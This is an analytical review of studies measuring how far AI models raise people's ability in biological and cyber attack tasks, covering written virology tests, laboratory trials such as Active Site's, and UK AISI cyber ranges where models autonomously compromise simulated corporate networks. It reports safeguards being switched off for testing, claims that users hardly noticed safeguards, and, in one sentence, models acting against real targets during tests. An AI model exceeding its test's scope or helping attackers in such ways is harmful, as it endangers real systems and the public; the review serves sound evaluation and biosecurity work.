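The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 22.2%. On the fourth, a test of general molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%.

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models did not improve people's results. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because they gave all participants the main scientific paper on the method. Much of a model's help may lie in finding the right paper. If so, the result is only slightly reassuring, because a real attacker would not start with the paper. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes this comparison less reliable than the others.

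### Why models alone often did better

The best model working alone often beat the novices who had models to help them. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test after a single prompt, while the novices scored 25.3% with up to an hour and a half to work. The novices must often have failed to get a correct answer from the models or rejected one they got. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

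The gap between novices with models and models alone could shrink as people learn to rely on models more or as developers make them easier to use. It could also close for a worse reason if users trust models on subjects where the models are wrong.

The novices clearly beat the models on one set, Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. This might show that people add something on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

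Participants were too confident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without were right about 35% of the time. If errors were independent, someone using a model who needed three answers and was certain of each would have about a 9% chance of being right on all three. A real attacker might find some errors by testing, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

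### How far the result extends

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for samples as small as 8 to 10 people, but in their own study only ten people did all the written tasks. These ten alternated between working with and without models, so each person's results with a model could be compared with their own results without one. This controls for differences in ability, but even thousands of answers from this group would be evidence about only ten people. Another 47 people with backgrounds in science or technology did the coding and long-form tasks, usually one task each.

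Motivation may have exaggerated the difference. Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist with a frustrating search. They could stop when they had made no substantial progress since the previous half-hourly check. They also knew whether they had the models, and a person who expects to fail without a model may give up sooner. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, warns that incentives can dramatically affect performance.

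The study's claim about safeguards is less well supported than its claim about accuracy. The researchers report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But the figure comes from a model's classification of written comments. Participants who never mentioned safeguards may never have encountered one, since several of the tests consist largely of ordinary biology questions. The same analysis also recorded model refusals for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who should not have had access to a model, so the coding was probably unreliable. Counting refusals in the chat logs would have provided better evidence.

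### From a score to a successful attack

A rubric score is not a probability of success, because one fatal error can ruin a plan that earns 64% of the marks. A 1.7-fold increase in the score also does not mean that an attack becomes 1.7 times as likely to succeed.

Take an invented plan with five essential steps, each worth a fifth of the marks. Suppose people with a model get each step right with probability 0.64, people without it do so with probability 0.37, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting all five right is

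with the model: 0.64⁵ = 10.7%

without the model: 0.37⁵ = 0.7%

The average score rises 1.7-fold, but the chance of a complete plan rises 15-fold. If the fifth step is instead so hard that everybody gets it wrong, people with the model can still score much higher on the other four, but nobody in either group has a workable plan. Without the scores for each step, a reader can't tell which of these cases a trial resembles.

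Testers have tried to make their scores reflect weak or missing steps in a plan. RAND's formula penalises a plan that is strong biologically but weak operationally, or the reverse, though not very severely. A flawless biological plan (9) with an unworkable operation (1) gets √(9 × 1) = 3, the same as a plan that scores 3 on both. OpenAI withheld marks for the advanced steps of a section when a participant had missed a preliminary one. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences were not statistically significant.

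Counting the people who score above a high bar is more relevant to risk than comparing averages, because an attack needs only one good plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also includes among its criteria how often users would succeed in producing and deploying a weapon. No trial at a computer can measure this. Graders can judge whether a plan looks workable, but they may miss a flaw that would appear in practice, or fail a plan for an error that its author would have noticed and corrected.

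### Control groups that use AI

The internet-only group is meant to show what people can do without a model, but its members can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that participants in a drug trial, by contrast, usually can't buy the treatment outside the trial. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone in the control group who used generative AI, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens. Zhang and colleagues told their participants to use a search tab without AI summaries and logged all use of the models on their own platform, but couldn't rule out use elsewhere.

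Secret use makes a model look less helpful than it is. Suppose a share c of the control group uses the model anyway, and a share u of the model group ignores it. If the model helps everyone who uses it equally, then

measured difference = (1 − c − u) × true difference.

With c = 20% and u = 10%, a true gain of 20 points would appear as 14. Both kinds of deviation are plausible. A small but notable share of OpenAI's model group never used GPT-4. OpenAI left these people in the analysis because real attackers might also ignore a useful tool. Including them is reasonable for estimating the effect of making a model available, but it understates the effect on people who use it.

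Testers can keep participants from knowing which group they are in by comparing two models, which isn't possible when one group has only the internet. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 20 participants playing novice attackers planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The testers hid the models' names, so participants didn't know which one they were using. Since anyone can already download Kimi K3, the comparison also addresses whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available.

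The result depended heavily on one participant with Kimi K3, who scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. The rest of the group shared about 10 points. If the groups were equal in size, removing this person would lower the Kimi average from about 6.6 to 1.1. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion, because the difference between Beam and Kimi K3 doesn't measure how much either adds to an internet search. The trial also had too few people to show whether the high scorer was unusually skilled or whether perhaps one novice in ten would do as well with the same model.

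## Trials of people working in a laboratory with a model

Some testers give people a laboratory and a model and measure what they manage to make. Few have done this, because such a trial takes months and needs premises, safety staff, and tasks that are harmless but hard. The largest, the 153-person trial mentioned in earlier sections, found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

### The Active Site trial

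*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarises a trial by Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts. Active Site recruited people with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from a biological field. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.

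The tasks followed the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials that could not be combined into anything dangerous. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Participants also had a warm-up task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid, and a later task, measuring an amount of RNA.

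Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using models before an independent statistician assigned them to groups. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

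The researchers tried to keep the internet-only group from using models by blocking chatbots and AI search summaries on the study's laptops and network, and by forbidding study at home. Four of the 76 people later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
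| Keeping cells alive (cell culture) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |

The researchers preregistered success at all three core tasks as the trial's main outcome. Slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without, but the difference was one person (p = 0.759). This was surprising because, on Zhang and colleagues' written problems, novices with much the same models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices with only the internet.

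The same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. Participants could start on the virus only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who both assembled the DNA and produced the virus had finished the core tasks. In the internet-only group, about 14 people assembled the DNA and 9 produced the virus. If the two were unrelated, about 1.7 people (14 × 9 ÷ 76) would be expected to have done both, but five did. Testing separate volunteers on each task and multiplying the success rates would therefore have underestimated the number of people able to complete all the core tasks by a factor of three.

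### Signs of a benefit

Cell culture provides the best evidence that the models helped. The success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher with a model, with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual cutoff. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts.

The researchers then repeated the comparison among the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of people with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the others, and the p-value fell to 0.025. Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison if those who are doing badly quit more often in one group. That is probably not a serious problem here, since the two groups lost 13 and 12 people. A bigger concern is that the researchers compared the groups on four individual tasks, including cell culture, without correcting for multiple comparisons, on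 the grounds that each task tests a distinct skill. With a Bonferroni correction the cutoff would be 0.0125, and neither comparison would be significant. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from models and not harm, and which make it easier to reach significance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also breaks the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate at every step except the last step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five, so a few unusually good people in one group can put it ahead at every step. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that people with language models tended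 to get further.

Getting further could matter even if participants don't finish. An attacker has no eight-week deadline, and one who is stuck near the end is presumably more likely to succeed eventually than one who never found the right materials. But the last steps may be the hardest, in which case faster progress through the early ones would make little difference to whether an attacker succeeds.

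### How large an effect the trial could have detected

With only nine successes in both groups together, the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the success rate without models and p₁ the rate with them. The constants correspond to a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p₀ = 6.6% and p₁ = 20%, the formula gives

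6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0180 = 76.

A trial of this size could therefore reliably detect a tripling of the success rate, but not a doubling. To detect a 1.4-fold rise, from 6.6% to 9.2%, it would have needed about 1,300 people in each group. The formula is approximate, and the researchers' exact test would require slightly more people.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other baselines.

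| Success rate without models | Smallest rate detectable with 76 people per group | As a ratio | People per group needed to detect a 1.4-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (all core tasks, as observed) | 20% | 3.0 | about 1,300 |
| 18.8% (all core tasks, as planned) | 36% | 1.9 | about 380 |
| 55.3% (cell culture, as observed) | 74% | 1.35 | about 53 |

The trial was less able to detect a difference between the groups than the researchers had planned, because the tasks were much harder for novices than they had expected. From pilot work and expert advice, they had predicted that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks, a difference that a trial of 150 people would very probably have detected. They had also expected 58.5% of the internet-only group to assemble the DNA, but 18% did.

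By a standard method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier proposed worrying if AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make influenza. The interval excludes a gain that large, at least for these simpler tasks, over eight weeks and with these models.

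The interval also excludes the 15-point gain (from 12% to 27%) that experts and superforecasters had predicted. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but they could still be right that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success by 2.25, because the trial's interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

### Combining the tasks afterwards

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. It allows for differences in participants' skill and assumes that a language model's effects on different tasks are probably similar. They estimate that access to a language model multiplies success on a "typical" laboratory task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold, is 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability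 of any benefit is 85.5%.

This estimate deserves less weight than the registered main outcome. The researchers fixed that outcome before the first session, so its result could not have influenced their choice. They chose to combine the tasks after the trial had proved uninformative on that outcome, and they could have combined them in many ways, such as leaving out the warm-up or assuming less similarity between tasks. Even researchers who make such choices honestly can end up with the analysis that happens to show an effect.

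The assumption that the tasks are similar also affects the estimate. People with language models succeeded at the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the others, but the statistical analysis estimates a 1.32-fold benefit. The estimate is higher because people with models did better at other tasks, mostly cell culture, and the analysis treats this as evidence about the core tasks too. That is reasonable if a model that helps with cell culture also helps with DNA work, but it may not, since the DNA task was the one on which people with models did slightly worse.

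To guard against picking a convenient answer, the researchers compared four versions of the statistical model and chose the one that best predicted held-back data. The other three gave similar overall estimates. However, all four depend on the same 153 people and five tasks, and five is very few from which to generalise to a typical task. The estimate of 1.42 is a sensible best guess, but the results are also compatible with no benefit, and they suggest that a benefit above about 2.6-fold is unlikely.

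### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1, a model released in 2024.

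On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had completed the task. A final chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without it. If o1 made no difference, a lead at least as large as the one after the first attempt would occur by chance about 26% of the time, and a lead at least as large as the one after two attempts would occur about half the time.

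The comparison is also less clear because specialists helped anyone who got stuck, including people in the internet-only group. This let researchers observe more people in the later stages, but it made the internet-only group look more capable than unaided novices would be.

The observations are more informative than the success rates. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Volunteers also found the voice and video distracting and went back to reading text. Switching to o1 fixed the errors about equipment, but its answers were often so long that they slowed volunteers down.

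Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance, because people vary too much and the studies will usually be too small. They suggest recording every mistake and dividing the work into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing the previous one. Dividing the work this way would have helped in the Active Site trial, where nearly half of the internet-only group could never attempt the virus because they had failed at cell culture.

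Closely observing ten people can show how a model misleads a novice, which no success rate would reveal. But only a comparison with people working without the model can show whether it helped or hurt, and developers' thresholds depend on whether a model makes enough difference. Larger trials can collect both kinds of evidence, as Active Site did by keeping chat logs and laboratory notebooks.

### The UK institute's studies

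UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is more alarming. In one study, people without relevant expertise wrote instructions for recovering a virus. Those with advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). CSIS compared this study with the Active Site trial.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models make it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert can write a feasible protocol. This wording treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. UK AISI did not give the success rates needed to convert one to the other. The ratio of probabilities would be about 4 if 5% of the internet group had succeeded, but only 1.6 if half had.

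Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory. The novices' task was to write protocols, which graders scored on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that an essential part was missing. The institute had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scale made sense. This is better than relying on graders alone, but it does not show that the novices could have carried out the protocols they wrote.

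The institute ran other studies in which novices did the laboratory work themselves. It reports only that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not report the number of participants, the success rate or a comparison group. In the Active Site trial, some novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model and slightly more succeeded without one, so success with a model does not by itself show that the model was responsible.

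The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because people who ask a model more questions may be more determined, and determined people would probably do better anyway. In the Active Site trial, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the estimate was so imprecise that heavier use could have been associated with anything from somewhat lower odds of success to more than double the odds. This result may therefore not conflict with the UK institute's. Outsiders could compare the two studies properly if the institute published its methods and numbers.

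### What novices got from the models

People with models in the Active Site trial sent an average of 23 messages a day. The models gave them clear step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For assembling DNA, the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific fragments and chemicals, and they often got these wrong. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but were no quicker to submit a correct one. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

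Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those who didn't became more convinced that a model would have helped. At the end, both groups named YouTube most often as a useful resource, ahead of any single model.

Part of the problem may have been how people used the models. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have led to better advice. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers could count only images uploaded to OpenAI's and Google's products, and some people may have uploaded theirs to Claude. People who uploaded more images also didn't do noticeably better at cell culture. More training might have helped, but the trial can't show by how much, because everyone got the same four hours.

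An attacker might spend months learning to use a model well, or might use it no better than the average participant. To measure how much this skill matters, testers could randomly assign some of the participants who have a model to receive much more training, or an expert who writes their prompts. If the expert's help raised success substantially, the low success rate among ordinary novices would be less reassuring, because people would eventually learn the same techniques or find software that applied them automatically.

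### Cost, delay and outdated models

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a METR post by one of the trial's researchers. The cost is less than the $2.9 million the post gives for LAB-Bench, though testers can run a benchmark on each new model at little extra cost. METR therefore considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, a bigger obstacle than money.

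The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial large enough to detect a modest effect would be expensive: detecting a 1.4-fold rise in the core success rate would take 2,600 people and cost about $32 million. The actual cost would be lower because many costs are fixed, but few laboratories could supervise so many novices. Making the tasks easier or giving people more time would be cheaper. If about half of the internet-only group succeeded, a trial of the present size could detect a similar rise. However, results on easier tasks are weaker evidence about the hard ones that would stop an attacker.

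The other difficulty is that these trials are slow, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four major models came out during the Active Site trial, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time the researchers published their results in February 2026, the models participants had mainly used were at least eight months old. Later models do better on the written tests, but nobody knows how much of that improvement would carry over to laboratory work.

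METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, independently of any particular release, and using them to interpret the results of faster tests. A developer could then say, for example, that a model with a certain score on a troubleshooting test resembles one that gave novices a certain benefit in the laboratory. Establishing such a relationship would take several trials, with models of different ability but similar participants and tasks. METR accepts that the proposal works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which excludes open-weight models.

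Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose using large trials to find the exact points where a model helps or misleads people, then turning those points into test questions that include the original images and sound. Developers could test every new model with these questions within hours. The questions would be closer to what novices ask than those written by virologists, but they would miss any way of using a model that people in the original trials had not thought of.

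### Newer models and more experienced people

No published randomised laboratory trial appears to have used a model released in 2026 or to have given models to people with laboratory experience. These gaps matter because current models may make fewer of the sequence errors that hindered novices in DNA assembly, and because, as critics of novice trials argue, experienced people may benefit first.

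The Active Site researchers checked whether models gave more help to people with more biology experience, and found no sign that they did. This is weak evidence about experts, because the researchers could check for the effect only in cell culture, and the most experienced participants had spent at most two weeks at a lab bench.

METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder. Experts are harder to recruit, and the threat scenarios involving them concern novel weapons, which have no established procedure to grade people against. A trial with moderately experienced people and established methods would be easier. Biology students who have finished a laboratory course could do the same tasks as the novices, and many more of them would probably finish, which would make the comparison more precise.

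Money for more of these trials may come from the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant to speed up medical research and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. A small part of that sum would pay for several trials as large as Active Site's, but companies that fund tests of their own products should have no say over which results are published.

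### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers run laboratory trials largely because many biosecurity experts think that tacit knowledge protects the public. They think a novice with perfect instructions would still fail without hands-on experience. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overestimate this barrier, which creates a false sense of security.

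They argue partly from history, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry to make a large bomb, and earlier efforts to write down in full how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they list things that make a technical project succeed and that a language model can put into words. They then talked with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

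The historical argument has some force, because if a determined amateur can learn dangerous chemistry alone, a personal teacher is not always necessary. But this amateur is one case, chosen because he succeeded, and most people who tried something similar and failed left no record. Chemistry also differs from work with living cells, which can die for reasons that are hard to see.

The conversations show that models could describe the work, but no novice tried to do it, so they don't show that one could. The two scientists asking the questions would also have known which details to request and which answers to doubt. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. In the Active Site trial, about 95% of novices could not finish a simpler version of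 the laboratory work, even with newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey used.

The trial also contains evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge, so it doesn't settle the dispute. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard, since people normally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, apparently with help from videos. More than 80% of the people in each group failed to assemble DNA, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for that task. Those are mistakes of explicit knowledge, which a better model could avoid. Brent and McKelvey may therefore be right that practical skill is a weaker barrier than many assessments assume, but wrong that the models of 2024 were enough to overcome the remaining barriers.

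The conditions of the trial were not clearly easier or harder than those an attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, ready-made DNA fragments and results from a sequencing company within a day, none of which an attacker could count on. They worked on separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project, and the virus they made is generally easier to produce than influenza. But they had only 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for advice.

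Manual skills may also matter less if machines take over the bench work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early projects in which AI designs the experiments and people carry them out, and raises the possibility of automating the laboratory work too. An attacker would still need access to the automated equipment, and its owner could refuse suspicious orders.

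A trial with a third group could test the disagreement more directly. One group would have the internet, another a model, and the third a correct protocol written by an expert for that laboratory. If the protocol group did no better than the internet group, novices must lack something other than instructions, and better models would help them little unless those models could also teach practical skill. If most of the protocol group succeeded, the main barrier would be finding correct instructions, and novices' chances would rise as models made fewer mistakes.

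## Tests of cyberattack ability and their containment

A cyberattack requires no lab work, so testers can have the model attempt the whole task without human help. They connect it to a computer and give it a target. A program checks the result, for example by comparing a password the model submits with the correct one, which avoids the disputes over rubrics that arise in written biology tests. The target can also be realistic, because a simulated company network runs the same operating systems and security products as a real one.

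Repeating such a test costs little. A typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra at the hardest test that the UK's AISI had built by late 2026 cost $168, a small fraction of what the Active Site laboratory trial cost per participant. AISI chose automated tests early on partly for their speed, because it often gets only a short time with a model before release, according to a talk from the institute, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

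A model that can attack a simulated company can also attack a real one. In summer 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed that models had acted against real targets during tests.

### From single exercises to real software

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which security professionals also use for training. Each challenge sets one problem, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a badly protected server. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

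In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a contest between AI and human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and matched 403 human teams on one-step problems, but people did far better on the final multi-step ones. These figures come from Hack The Box itself, and Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reported them when the company launched a product for testing AI.

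Exploit development, which means writing a program that uses a flaw in other software to gain control or access, is harder. Some tests give the model a known flaw and ask for a working exploit, while others make it find the flaw too. It matters a lot whether the testers planted that flaw. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes how Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, tested nine frontier models. All nine scored close to the maximum on a planted flaw but zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. One genuine flaw is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a model that finds every planted flaw may still miss real ones.

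A newer model has done better on real systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which also runs tests for OpenAI, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra at several levels.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a complete attack, recovering from failures on the way | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | Find unknown flaws in real software and hardware | 14% | 63% |
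| FrontierCyber, Medium | Same | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | Same | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | Same | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of Irregular's 22 single exercises at least once, so those exercises will probably be of little use for comparing later models. The FrontierCyber scores are more informative, but odd. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either each level has too few challenges for a stable score, or the labels reflect what is difficult for people, which differs from what is difficult for models. In both cases, the zero on Elite challenges is weak evidence that a model is far from solving one.

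### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. A single exercise can show that a model is able to use a technique, but on a range the model has to choose among techniques for hours and use what it gained at one step to take the next. Testers can record how many steps it completes as well as whether it reaches the goal.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two AISI cyber ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one for a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models on them, released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance kept rising with the computing budget, as it did on AISI's other cyber tasks.

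The corporate range is called The Last Ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. CyberScoop reported that by May, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would have led by three or more about 18% of the time even if the two versions had been equally good. The first completions were stronger evidence of progress, because no earlier model had finished.

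Counting completed steps can give a different impression of a model's progress than counting completed runs. If a model passes each step with the same probability r, and a run ends at the first failure, its chance of finishing all 32 steps of The Last Ones is r³².

| Chance of passing each step (r) | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 96.3% | 18 | 30% |
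| 98.4% | 25 | 60% |

On these assumptions, Mythos Preview needed to improve by only two percentage points per step to double its completion rate. A tester who counted only completed runs would have seen almost no change while the average rose from 9 steps towards 18, and then a sudden jump. In practice, though, steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry. The newer Mythos Preview finished the seven steps of Cooling Tower less often than the 32 steps of The Last Ones, so the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty.

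### Zero Energy

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended network in which AISI planted a route to the goal. This guarantees that the task is possible, but it also means that the network contains the weaknesses a model needs. AISI therefore spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, helped review its design.

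The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection on its computers. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login details. To succeed, it must obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the research section's main administrator account. AISI tells the model this objective but gives it no hints.

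AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026 that two had. The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
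|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (at 95% confidence), which is still very high for a task that AISI had expected to remain unsolved all year. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the 50-million-token limit from some of AISI's earlier tests would have stopped at least half of the runs before they finished.

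Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI thinks this behaviour supports OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity.

AISI attached a long list of caveats, and they don't all point in the same direction.

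| Condition in the test | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than with the public versions |
| Automated protection, but no person or AI responding to alarms | Easier |
| A router error gave the models access to protected internal systems from the start | Easier |
| One of Windows' built-in security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Easier |
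| The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier than a fully updated network |
| The only goal was one administrator's password | Easier than a complete attack, which also has to steal or damage something |
| A small network with no cloud services, unlike most companies' | Unclear |
| No real users and no neglected old systems | Harder, because attackers often exploit both |
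| No internet access | Harder |
| One set of tools, a limited budget and no human guidance | Harder |

The router error undermines the headlines about models "breaking in". AISI had wanted the models to get past the outer machines first, but they began from what it called "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result therefore concerns what a model can do once it has a foothold, which still matters because one employee who opens a malicious file can give an attacker a similar foothold. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models from both outside and inside it.

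The lack of defenders probably matters more. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, and a competent security team might notice an intruder in that time. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, told organisations not to take the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened target, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks unaided. Both statements can be true because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

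The results don't establish whether the Astra models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, though Infosecurity Magazine also wrote that the tests show they are. Mythos Preview's published scores come from the easier ranges, and AISI says it still expects to test other companies' models. The direct comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on the same range.

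### Kimi K3 and the gap to open-weight models

AISI can test GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards because OpenAI allows it. Anyone can try to run an open-weight model without its safeguards, so its underlying ability matters more. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI, the US testing centre at NIST, jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of their tests, ExploitBench, which gives models a vulnerability and measures how often they develop a complete exploit for it. According to AISI, they concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed models from US companies.

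How reassuring this is depends on how quickly the leading models improve. AISI separately found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh uses a gap of four to six months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

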